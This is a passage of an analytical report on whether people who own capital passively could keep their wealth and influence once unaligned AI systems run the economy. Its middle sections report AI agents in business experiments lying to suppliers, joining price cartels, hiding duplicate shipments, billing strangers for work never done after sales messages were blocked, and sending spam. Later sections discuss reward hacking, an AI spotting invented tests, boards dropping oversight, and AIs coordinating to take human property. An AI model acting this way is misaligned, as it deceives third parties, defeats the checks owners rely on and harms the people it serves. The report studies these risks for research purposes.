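Trammell and Patel similarly conclude that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, those who invest roughly according to the Kelly criterion will almost certainly own nearly everything eventually. If saving rates and access to investments differ, they expect the world's wealth to end up with those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can commit to continuing to do so.

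They also think mistakes would become permanent. Today an heir who wastes a fortune can get a job, and his children can start again. If machines did all the work, there would be no wages, so a family that wasted its fortune could never catch up.

People begin with one of these four advantages, because they own nearly everything now. An unaligned AI could easily have the other three. Trammell and Patel note that AIs may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy. Zvi Mowshowitz finds it funny that Trammell and Patel treat charitable trusts, but not AIs, as growing owners of capital.

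They advise anyone who wants a larger place in this future to take unusually large risks until they are rich, although most who try will go broke. Aligned owners as a group should ignore this advice, because they already have the lead and would probably lose it by taking such risks.

### Advisers, trusts and taxes

People don't need to be as patient as an AI if they can hire an aligned one to manage their wealth. An owner could tell it to hold the whole market, pay her a living allowance and reinvest the rest. This takes little skill, so an alignment tax would hardly affect how well the AI does it where every asset is for sale.

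However, the owner can change her mind and ask for a splurge, and it is unclear whether the adviser should refuse. Wei Dai saw a conflict between respecting an owner's wishes, including her mistakes, and competing successfully over the long run. Christiano answered that the wish he had in mind was more like "make me money, and keep me in control of it" than an order to start a particular kind of company. That answer helps with bad business plans, but not much with an owner who understands the price of a splurge and still wants one.

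A trust could keep an owner from spending her wealth too quickly. Families can already leave wealth to descendants without giving them the right to spend it quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect more families to do so. But if she can't break the trust, she also can't dismiss an AI trustee that turns out to be unaligned, so protecting herself against her own impatience would mean giving up some control over the AI.

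Charitable foundations could also save on people's behalf. US law makes most of them spend at least 5% of their assets a year, and Trammell and Patel think this requirement would be almost meaningless if returns were many times higher. A foundation would grow fast at such returns, but its wealth relative to that of an AI that spent nothing would still halve every 14 years, whatever return they both earned.

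A majority of voters could also tax the savers. Suppose a government taxes all wealth at 1% a year and divides the money only among people, not AIs. People spend 3% of their wealth a year and the AIs spend nothing. People's share of wealth stops falling when it reaches a third, because the payment of 1% of all wealth then equals 3% of theirs and covers what they spend. With a 3% tax, their share wouldn't fall at all.

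Many economists prefer consumption taxes because they don't discourage saving. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that AIs don't consume in the ordinary sense, so a consumption tax would fall on people and speed up their loss of wealth.

Trammell and Patel also consider a minimum spending rule, which would stop the most patient savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Mowshowitz thinks the rule would cause enormous waste and that nobody could define "spending" well enough to enforce it. If the rule did work on an unaligned AI that was saving to build telescopes, the AI would presumably comply by building them earlier.

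Capital can also leave a country that taxes it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She leaves her old factories where they are and puts all her new investment in the other country. At a return of 5%, it takes her around a decade to have twice as much there as in the country that raised its tax. At 100%, it takes a year. A government in a fast-growing economy would therefore have very little time to agree on a common tax with its neighbours.

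## Whether operators would pay investors what they owe

An owner who spends little and holds the whole market still depends on the operators of her companies to hand over her share of the profits. The fifth premise is that they will, and that the law will make them if they don't. *Diversion* is an operator's use of investors' capital for its own ends, by theft, waste or self-dealing. An owner agrees to the operator's cut in advance, but diversion comes on top of that cut, and she may never find out about it.

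### The principal-agent problem

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors were "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own", and so watched over it less anxiously than partners in a private firm watched over theirs. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) turns this complaint into a theory. A *principal* hires an *agent* to act for her and lets him make some of the decisions. If each looks after their own interests, he will sometimes decide against hers. She can pay to watch and restrict him (*monitoring*), and he can pay to guarantee his good conduct (*bonding*). Some loss usually remains after both, and the paper counts this loss, together with the spending on monitoring and bonding, as *agency costs*.

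Suppose a man owns a whole company and would like a £1,000 painting for his office, but it is worth only £300 to him, so he doesn't buy it. If he then sells four fifths of the company, the same painting costs him £200 and the other shareholders £800, so he buys it. If the shareholders expected this, they paid less for their shares, and he bore the cost himself. A founder who can prove he won't spend the company's money this way therefore gets a better price for his shares, which helps explain why companies would publish accounts and hire independent auditors even if no law required it.

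Another reason lenders want an operator to risk his own money is that it discourages him from taking bad gambles. A gamble that turns £100 into either £150 or £40 with equal chances loses £5 on average. An operator who has borrowed the whole £100 would still want to take it, because he keeps £50 if it succeeds and his lenders lose £60 if it fails. If he had put up £60 himself and borrowed only £40, he would bear the £60 loss and turn the gamble down.

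### What an operator could steal

Phelan (2025), in *On the Optimality of Differential Asset Taxation*, works out how large the operator's stake has to be. In his model, an entrepreneur runs a risky business with capital that other people supply. She can cheat them by underreporting her profits and consuming part of the difference, or by running off with part of the capital.

Investors can't tell whether an operator who reports low profits is lying or unlucky, so they have to make her pay for bad results either way. If hiding £1 of profit wastes 50p and leaves her 50p to enjoy, she must bear about half of every gain and loss, or she would be better off hiding profits.

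Absconding limits how much capital she can have in the first place. If she can take a fraction ι of the capital k and live on the interest at a rate ρ, then absconding gives her an income of ριk for ever. She stays honest only if her job is worth at least that much to her. Call its value u, measured as a certain yearly income. The most that investors can safely give her is

k = u / (ρι)

At an interest rate of 5%, investors can trust someone whose job is worth £1 million a year to run £100 million if she could take a fifth of it. If she could take two fifths, they could trust her with only £50 million.

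These limits create a lasting gap between what insiders and outsiders earn. An entrepreneur with much of her wealth in one business wants an extra return for the risk, so she stops expanding while the business still earns more than the interest rate. Outside lenders receive only the interest rate. In Phelan's model, the gap closes as cheating becomes impossible.

Di Tella (2017), in *Optimal Regulation of Financial Intermediaries*, finds a similar division in funds and banks. The insiders who run them must keep part of the equity to deter them from stealing, and they receive all the excess return, while outside investors earn the market rate. He cites an average stake of 17.4% for officers and directors in finance, insurance and property companies. He estimates from market data that the insiders' equity earned 4.26 percentage points a year more than its exposure to market risk would justify,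 and almost 14 points at the peak of the financial crisis. If an unaligned AI with 1% of all wealth earned an extra 4.26 points a year on everything it owned, its wealth would match the aligned owners' in about 108 years.

In Di Tella's examples, diversion is hard to spot because it looks like ordinary trading. Mutual funds set their share price at 4pm. In a scandal that broke in 2003, one fund allegedly let favoured clients buy at that price after later news had raised the value of the fund's assets. The other investors paid for the difference, and the clients repaid the managers by leaving money in funds that charged fees. Di Tella contrasts this with a worker who drives an expensive forklift. The worker might damage it, but his job doesn't involve buying and selling forklifts, so he can't easily turn it into cash.

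A stake should restrain an unaligned AI too, as long as the AI wants wealth for later use and can't seize everything at once. But the AI needs wealth to put up a stake. If unaligned AIs own 1% of the world's wealth and have to supply 17.4% of the equity in each firm they run, they can run less than 6% of the world's firms by value (ignoring debt). The rest of the capital stays with aligned operators and is still subject to the alignment tax. Aligned owners can move more of it to unaligned AIs only as those AIs grow richer, which the owners wanted to prevent.

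### How much loss an owner can accept

The *loss rate* λ is the fraction of an owner's capital that she expects to lose each year to diversion or confiscation. Adding it to this report's two-operator model gives a rule for choosing between operators. With an unaligned operator, her wealth grows at (1 − φ)A − λ, where A is the gross return and φ the operator's cut. With an aligned operator it grows at (1 − τ)A. Passive ownership leaves her richer only if

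φA + λ < τA

With A and τ both at 10%, fees and expected losses together must stay below one percentage point a year.

Diversion that investors expect works like a fee. An operator known to steal 50p a year from every £100 has to charge 50p less than an honest one, or its investors will leave. Diversion that investors don't expect is more dangerous, because they do nothing to avoid it.

The rule concerns one owner's wealth in pounds. The effect on the aligned owners' share of all wealth also depends on where the losses go. If an operator wastes the money on a useless factory, no rival gets richer, and the rule also holds for the aligned owners' share. If people steal the money, it stays among people. If an unaligned AI steals and reinvests it, the loss counts twice, as fees do, and the limit falls to about 15% of τA.

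| Alignment tax τ (A = 10%) | Most that fees and losses can take before an owner is poorer than with an aligned operator | Most they can take before aligned owners fall to half of all wealth sooner than by competing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point a year | 0.15 points |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 0.37 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 0.74 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 1.3 points |

If A were 100% a year, every limit would be ten times higher, but that would help only if theft didn't speed up along with everything else.

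Low fees can make theft more tempting. Suppose an operator manages £100 for an owner who spends her returns, so the fund never grows, and competition has cut its fee to 10p a year. At a 10% return, all its future fees are worth £1 today. If it could steal £20, the prospect of losing her business wouldn't deter it. A fee of £2 a year would deter it, but that is twice what the rule allows when τ is 10%. An owner who reinvests is somewhat safer, because the fees she will pay grow with her fund.

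Holding thousands of companies protects an owner against a few dishonest ones, but not if all the companies run on copies of the same AI and default together. A 1% yearly chance of losing everything has the same λ as a steady loss of 1% a year. After a century, the steady loss would leave the owner with 37% of what she would otherwise have had, while the yearly risk would give her a 63% chance of having nothing.

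The Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, therefore tells her to hold some capital back even when the average favours the unaligned operators. If they charge nothing and there is a yearly chance p that they take everything they run, the fraction to place with them is

1 − p / (τA)

With τA at one point and p at half a point, she should leave half her wealth with aligned operators.

### What human insiders take

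Two well-known studies estimate how much people divert from investors. Dyck and Zingales, in *Private Benefits of Control* (2004), examined 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000. A buyer who pays more per share for control than the market price presumably expects benefits that ordinary shareholders don't get, such as perks or cheap deals with his other companies. The extra payment averaged 14% of the value of the company's equity, ranging from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil.

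That 14% is the value of all future benefits. At a return of 10%, it corresponds to about 1.4% of the equity each year, more than the one point the rule allows. In Brazil it would be 6.5 points. Dyck and Zingales found smaller benefits in countries where more people read newspapers, companies paid their taxes and competition was strong, so the loss rate depends a good deal on outside scrutiny.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), estimated how much fraud goes undetected. When the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Comparing these clients with other companies suggested that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. They concluded that about 10% of large listed US companies commit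 securities fraud in any year, with a likely range of 7–14%, and that fraud destroys 1.6% of share value each year.

Taken at face value, 1.6 points a year would make passive ownership a bad choice unless the alignment tax were above 16%. If unaligned AIs collected all 1.6 points, the owners' share of wealth would halve in about 43 years.

But these figures probably overstate the danger to someone who owns the whole market. Some of the loss is destruction, which enriches nobody. False accounts also make some investors overpay for shares that others sell, and a diversified owner is often on both sides of these trades. She also doesn't need to subtract 1.6 points from past share returns, because the 5.1% that shareholders earned in the twentieth century already reflects the losses from fraud.

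The harder problem is that figures for human managers may not apply to AIs. An unaligned AI might not fear prison or the loss of a career, which a dishonest manager risks, and it could use any amount of stolen capital, whereas a person can spend only so much. But an investor could test an AI by running a thousand copies of it through invented temptations, which she can't do with a human manager, though a capable AI might recognise the test.

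### AI systems that run businesses

The best direct evidence about AI operators comes from small experiments, many of them by the safety company Andon Labs. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because it forgot orders, misread delivery dates or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

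Newer models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to find suppliers, haggle by email, set prices and deal with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The researchers tell it they will judge it only on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September, including some from a version in which several models compete at the same location.

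| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, made a policy of hiding duplicate shipments |
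| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had access to the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The second supplier matched the invented price.

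The victims in Andon Labs' examples were suppliers, customers and rivals. No model stole from its owner, and the lies about prices made the owner richer. But a passive owner of the whole economy gains little from such lies, because she also owns part of the supplier. Cartels are more worrying for her, because operators who agree on the price of soda might also agree on their fees.

GPT-6 Astra was honest and still kept its lead. But GPT-6 Sol, from the same company and generation, lied where Astra hadn't, and Opus 5.5 refused to join the cartels that Opus 5 had joined. An operator's good record is therefore weak evidence of how its next version will behave. Human investors rely heavily on reputation, which would protect them less if the operator changed every few months.

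AI systems have fared worse with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three of the newest models thought up and ran fifteen businesses, including a seller of funeral programmes and a translation service. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help, and that the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. All fifteen lost money, about $2,700 in total, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent so little.

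Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment with looser rules. Seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they earned nothing. After email providers blocked its sales messages, Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. The experimenters lost nearly $3,200, about $2,800 of which they spent on running the models.

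AI operators have so far lost owners more money through incompetence and gullibility than through theft. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that a Stockholm café run by Google's Gemini took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent over $16,000, some of it on setting up. Gemini bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a small office shop in 2025 and at first lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked. A second phase, with newer models and improved tools, went better. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions a related vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away all its stock.

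None of these experiments can give a value for λ, because they lasted only days or months, involved tiny sums and used models that had little to gain from stealing from their owners. But they suggest that a model told to maximise one number may neglect whatever that number doesn't measure.

Wang and Huang (2026) prove a general version of this in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. If an AI's work has more aspects than anyone measures, and the measurements influence the AI at all, it will put too little effort into the unmeasured aspects. The problem grows with the number of tools the AI can use, because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. Counting one for each tool and one for each pair, ten tools can create 55 things to check and a hundred can create 5,050. An auditor who makes one check per tool would cover 18% of them with ten tools and 2% with a hundred.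 The proof doesn't show how much money the gaps would cost. Investors can easily count dividends, but they might miss worn-out machines, hidden debts and favours to other AIs.

### Firms that outrun their boards

Investors might lose control even if no one intends to steal from them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that buy software to do their managers' work. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones trade with each other faster than people can follow, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from the rest of the economy. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving them or just placating them. Eventually the companies use up the land, water and air that people need.

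Critch blamed competitive pressure to produce. He argued that it would push the world along this path whichever jobs the machines took over first, so aligning one system or closing one company wouldn't be enough.

Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders got so little. A firm whose AI was loyal to its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as quickly as the other firms, and still deliver the proceeds when the shareholders asked. If food ran short, it would put as much effort into securing food as other firms put into securing electricity. The firms in the story weren't maximising profit in the normal sense, since the profit never reached the owners. He concluded that the machines must be badly misaligned with the people they worked for, and that the story was dangerous only to the extent that they were misaligned.

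Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A board might at first meet regularly to correct its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the machine to carry on without them, even if the machine warns that it will serve the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement. Small errors can then compound. A system that preserves 99.99% of what its owners want at each step preserves almost nothing after a million steps.

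Christiano didn't accept that such a machine was nearly aligned. He argued that a machine is misaligned in the plainest sense if it keeps someone's property unless she checks on it every day. Another reader thought the two disagreed mainly about how hard the checks would be. A system might be only slightly misaligned if one team could do the checks in a few days, but it was probably far from aligned to begin with if they took a large part of the effort of training it.

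Under the decision rule, the meetings are part of the alignment tax. If they cost a company one percentage point of return a year and the board expects to lose only half a point without them, the board will drop them. Each board counts only its own company's expected losses, so companies may drop more checks than their owners as a group would want.

Christiano is more convincing about loyal machines, since it is hard to see why one would refuse to pay its shareholders. But his answer does little to help the passive owner, who has deliberately hired operators that aren't loyal. She needs contracts, audits and stakes in place of loyalty, and Critch's story describes how competition could erode those protections.

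The reply to Millidge that imagined aristocrats with loyal industrialists has the same limit. Its writer expected fully competitive aligned AI to remove the principal-agent problem and people's informational disadvantage, but sympathized with Millidge's pessimism about the case where aligned AI isn't competitive. If the alignment tax is large, unaligned operators may also outmatch the aligned auditors who check them, so λ probably rises with τ.

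Suppose the alignment tax is 50%, the gross return is 10% a year, and unaligned operators charge no fee but divert four percentage points of the return and reinvest the money for themselves. They still pay an owner 6%, while an aligned operator pays her 5%, so each owner acting alone chooses an unaligned operator. If they all do, the aligned owners' share of all wealth falls from 99% to half in about 17 years. The same fall would have taken 92 years if they had all run their own capital with aligned AI.

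## Whether the law would go on protecting idle owners

Suing an operator that cheats her helps an investor only if a court will hear the case and a state will enforce the ruling. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that a property right is often just a row in a database kept by a state or a company. To protect that right, the state needs enough force to impose its rulings, enough information to notice when someone breaks them, and the will to enforce them independently. Most economic models take this for granted, and Kulveit gives Trammell's essay on the 22nd century as an example.

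Courts already protect many people who contribute only capital, such as a baby who inherits a house or a retired teacher who draws a pension for life. But the baby has relatives, the teacher can vote, and the judges expect to grow old themselves. Unaligned AIs would need some other reason to respect an idle owner's claims.

### Why AIs might uphold property

AIs might respect an idle owner's property because they own property too. An AI that trades, signs contracts and saves needs protection from other AIs, and seizing people's property would set a precedent that could be used against it. Governments don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because people of 70 would expect to be next. AIs would have a similar reason for restraint, since each generation becomes obsolete when a better one arrives, and an outdated model living on its savings would be in much the same position as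 an idle human owner.

AIs might also struggle to agree on whose property to seize. If cheap, simple models did most jobs and highly capable ones did a few, there might be no clear division between people and AIs. A campaign by workers against idle owners would threaten many AIs as well. Fighting also usually uses more resources than trading, particularly against people too weak to be a threat.

Supporters of this argument don't usually say how strong the deterrent is, but it is easy to estimate roughly. Suppose AIs could seize all human wealth at no cost and divide it among themselves. The precedent would then raise each AI's yearly risk of losing its own wealth in the same way. The table shows how long that extra risk would take to cancel the gain.

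| People's share of all wealth | AIs' wealth after the seizure | Years to cancel the gain, extra risk 0.1% a year | Years, extra risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times as large | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 times | 690 | 69 |
| 90% | 10 times | 2,300 | 230 |
| 99% | 100 times | 4,600 | 460 |

The deterrent works best when people have almost nothing left to take, which is a problem for passive ownership because it is supposed to keep people rich. A patient enough AI might still leave a 99% share alone, because a small permanent risk to its own wealth eventually outweighs any single gain. But when one AI loses its wealth, another usually collects it, so AIs as a group would lose only what the disorder wasted. The deterrent is therefore probably weaker than the table suggests.

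### Rules that protect only AIs

AIs would have no deterrent if they could rob people without making one another feel less safe. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that if people weren't losing their wealth fast enough, AIs would at some point coordinate to take it while respecting each other's property. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power.

In Uganda, for example, Idi Amin expelled the country's Asian minority in 1972. They owned much of its commerce, and he gave their businesses to his supporters. The economy suffered badly, and in the 1990s the government returned many of the properties and invited the owners back. Uganda had expelled the people who knew how to run the businesses. AIs that took shares from passive owners wouldn't have this problem, since they would already be running the businesses.

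The law could also distinguish human bodies from computers about as clearly as it can distinguish anything, even if AIs vary a lot in ability. And once technology stopped advancing, AIs might be able to predict whether robbing people would ever backfire.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares relying on human property law in a world of superintelligent AIs to waving a crayon note at the sea to claim that you own it. This is a good objection to the view that human judges and police would restrain such AIs. In the more careful version of the argument, AIs restrain each other under laws that descend from ours, but its proponents still have to explain why the AIs would keep the parts of those laws under which people get paid.

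### Losing a stake by due process

Owners could also lose their wealth without anyone openly abolishing their rights. *Keeping capital is the challenge* expects capital to become much more valuable, but doubts that ordinary owners could defend it. In one example, a company buys out small investors' OpenAI shares at a surprisingly low price, and the previous majority shareholders turn out to have invested in the buyer. In another, Google hires its important investors and pays them large salaries instead of dividends.

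Suppose insiders own 60% of a company that earns £10 a year, and outsiders own 40%. If the company pays out everything as dividends, the insiders get £6 and the outsiders £4. If it first pays the insiders £5 in salaries, the remaining £5 gives the insiders £3 and the outsiders £2. The insiders now collect £8 in total, and the outsiders get half as much as before, although they still own 40% of the shares.

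Laws that protect small shareholders forbid much of this today, but the companies with the best AI would be well placed to find ways around them. And an owner has to understand what happened before she can sue. The essay also imagines an infected home network that shows a man fake news reports, videos and account balances until he believes that his Nvidia shares are worthless. Someone in his position couldn't prove that anyone had taken the shares, because he couldn't find out what he owned.

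The essay still advises people to invest, since their wages may fall, but it advises against counting on holding capital for very long after AI can do all their work. It compares the danger to a group of French nobles making the law so complicated that the other nobles lose their estates without a revolution.

People could hire aligned AI lawyers, but these would have the same weakness as aligned auditors. If the alignment tax were large, the other side would have better lawyers, and perhaps better lawmakers too.

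### A state that doesn't need its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states treat their people fairly well mainly because they need them. People pay most of the taxes, staff government offices and fight wars. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and even a dictator depends on police and soldiers who might refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt.

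The paper compares the future to *rentier states*, countries that live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI did most of the work and paid most of the tax, every state could become a little like this. AI could also replace soldiers and police who might have disobeyed, and help the government stop protests before they start.

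A state living on taxes from capital would depend on the capital but not on its passive owners, because a factory can yield the same tax whoever owns it. A shareholder can't withhold her capital the way a striking worker withholds labor, since she can only sell her share to someone else. Her best threat is to put her new savings in another country. That threat would carry some weight while people did most of the world's saving, less as AIs built up savings of their own, and none if the state took the money first.

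Public payments have a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people come to live on money from the state, the state gains power over them as they lose power over it.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that states would have less reason to serve ordinary citizens, but he expects power to end up with a few officials, executives and capital owners. If their AIs were truthful, these people would learn that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. He guesses that a world where alignment is solved and every human still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* also considers concentrated power more likely than complete disempowerment.

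If Davidson is right, people as a group might keep their wealth while the retired teacher loses hers. But his reply depends on leaders having AI they can trust, and he says he is much more sympathetic to the paper's argument if alignment isn't solved. The ownership proposal is for a world in between, where aligned AI exists but works less well than unaligned AI. Its leaders would be tempted to govern with unaligned AI for the same reason that investors use it to run companies.

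Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. How much time depends partly on whether AI progress continues without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that several of the gradual scenarios assume it does.

### Markets that disappeared

History gives some idea of how often owners lose everything. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) has continuous records of shares and bonds since 1900 for 21 countries, and shares did better than bonds in all of them. That group leaves out two large markets where investors lost everything, Russia after the revolution of 1917 and China after 1949.

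If 2 markets out of 23 fail completely in 126 years, the average loss rate λ is about 0.07% a year. Weighting the markets by value gives almost the same rate. MoneyWeek's *Why optimistic investors will triumph over doom and gloom* puts Russia at about 9% of the world's stock market in 1900, and losing 9% of one's wealth once in 126 years averages about 0.07% a year.

The true figure is probably higher. Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets* notes that the Communist governments of Eastern Europe didn't compensate investors either, and Cuba and Egypt nationalised most large companies around 1960. Adding eight more total losses and no more survivors to the list raises the rate to about 0.3% a year. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since many small markets also survived.

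With a 10% return and a 10% alignment tax, an owner could afford to lose one percentage point a year to fees and theft, and both rates are well below that. If unaligned AIs collected the losses, aligned owners' share of all wealth would fall from 99% to half in nearly a thousand years at the lower rate, or about 230 years at the higher one. If the owners competed instead, the same fall would take 460 years.

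The risk of confiscation also shouldn't count fully against passive ownership, because a government can seize a factory run by the owner's own aligned AI just as it can seize her shares. Only the extra risk of confiscation from being passive matters when she chooses between operators.

Owners can lose a great deal without a revolution. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collected share prices from 39 markets. Between 1921 and 1996, US prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. Over 75 years, US prices multiplied about 24 times, while prices in the median market less than doubled.

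These figures leave out dividends, and weak property rights explain only part of the gap. But *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (Goetzmann and Jorion, 1997), an earlier version of the study, observed that political upheaval, war and financial crises had struck most countries other than the United States. The American record therefore makes property look safer than it has been in most countries.

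### Why the old loss rate may not apply

In the past, a state that confiscated property hurt its own economy. Owners often managed their own businesses, and when they fled they took their skills and contacts with them. Governments also needed people to keep saving and building, which few would do if they expected to lose what they saved or built. A passive owner has no skills the economy needs, and AIs could do the saving.

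Past owners also had allies in shopkeepers, farmers and workers with small savings, who wanted secure property, could vote and could refuse to work. In a world where humans were all idle owners, their votes might no longer decide anything.

The rate could also fall. Many poor people supported the revolutions in Russia and China because they wanted land and food. An AI workforce might have no such grievance, and well-designed laws could keep AIs from voting or holding office. But 126 years of human politics are weak evidence in either direction.

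The rate might also depend on how much the economy changes rather than on how much time passes. If a century of growth took ten years, a century of political upheaval might happen in those ten years too. A λ of 0.3% would then become 3%, though returns would also be about ten times higher.

Losing their capital would hurt people far more than it did in the past. If a worker earns £30,000 a year and gets another £5,000 from £100,000 of savings, a 5% return, losing the savings cuts her income by a seventh, and she can start saving again from her wages. A person with no wages needs £700,000 at the same return to have the same £35,000 a year. If she loses it, she has no income from which to save again.

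Hyperinflation wiped out the value of German bonds in 1922 and 1923 and ruined many families who had lived on the interest, but most Germans still had work. In a fully automated economy, people could not rebuild a lost fortune through work, whether it had been confiscated or they had wasted it.

### Spreading wealth across countries

Holding shares in a thousand companies protects an owner if one company fails, but not if a parliament cancels all her shares at once. To protect against that, she needs to hold property under several legal systems.

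Suppose each country has a 10% chance of confiscating everything in the next century. An owner with all her wealth in one country has a 10% chance of losing it all. If she divides it equally among ten countries whose risks are independent, she should still expect to lose a tenth of it, because spreading her wealth doesn't lower λ, but her chance of losing everything falls to one in ten billion.

Owning shares in every country would have worked well in 1917. A Russian who owned only Russian shares lost everything, while someone who held the whole world's shares lost about 9%. Few people could have invested this way, because most had little access to foreign markets for much of the twentieth century. Britain, for example, kept its exchange controls until 1979, according to MoneyWeek.

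The modern market portfolio is less evenly spread. Dimson and colleagues estimate that American shares make up about 62% of the value of the world's shares, so one change to American law could affect most of a passive owner's listed wealth. To guard against this, she would have to hold a smaller proportion of American shares than the market does, and she would then fall behind the market whenever American shares outperformed the rest.

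Foreign owners are also easy targets. Investment Officer lists 2022 as the second time the Russian market was a total loss. After the invasion of Ukraine, sanctions and Russian counter-measures left many foreign investors unable to sell, and their funds wrote the shares down to almost nothing. Russians kept their shares and were soon trading them in Moscow again. An economy of AIs could put all people in the position of those foreign investors, while the market worked normally for the AIs.

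Legal systems can also fail together. Someone who had spread her wealth across Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria in 1939 would have had five governments and five sets of courts to protect it. Within about ten years, Soviet-backed Communist governments would have nationalised most of it in all five countries. If many states used copies of the same few AI models to draft laws, judge cases and command police, a single flaw in those models could cause an owner to lose property on every continent.

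People could reduce this danger by using only aligned AI in courts, share registers and police forces, even if they let unaligned AI run the factories. Suppose this work would take 2% of output with unaligned AI, and aligned AI needs twice the resources. The extra cost is another 2% of output. If everyone pays it through taxes in proportion to their wealth, people's share of wealth doesn't fall.

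Armies are harder to keep aligned than courts and police, because a country with less effective forces may lose a war. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of rivalry to push states towards giving AI more power over defence. A country that kept its courts and police aligned could still lose its property laws if it were defeated by a neighbour that hadn't.

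## Whether a share of wealth is a share of influence

If every court is honest and every operator pays its shareholders in full, an owner with 1% of the world's wealth can expect about 1% of the world's capital income. The sixth premise is the stronger claim that she also has 1% of the influence over what happens in the world.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three things people could lose to AI: freedom from illegitimate control, the ability to build a good life for themselves, and influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Dividends can pay for a good life, but they don't obviously give people a say in those decisions.

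### Payouts without votes

An ordinary share combines two kinds of right. *Cash-flow rights* entitle the holder to part of what the company pays out. *Control rights* let her help decide what it does, mostly by voting for directors. A company can sell cash-flow rights to the public while its founders keep nearly all the control.

Anthropic did this when it went public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the classes of shares in the company's October filing, including these four:

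| Class | Main holders | Cash-flow rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% on almost everything, including any directors the trust doesn't choose |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires them |
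| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission | None | Elects a majority of the board |

If aligned owners bought every Class A share and all voted the same way, one Class F share with no claim on the profits could still outvote them. According to the filing, Class A shareholders will usually be unable to change the result of any vote. Their votes become decisive when most of the founders can't agree, because the Class F share then follows the split among Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

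Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely. He thinks that they could overrule the trust with the employees' help and that the trust would take over only after enough founders had left.

Founders and trustees are people, so this structure gives no power to unaligned AI. But investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion without getting control of it, and they might accept similar terms from a company in which an AI held a controlling share.

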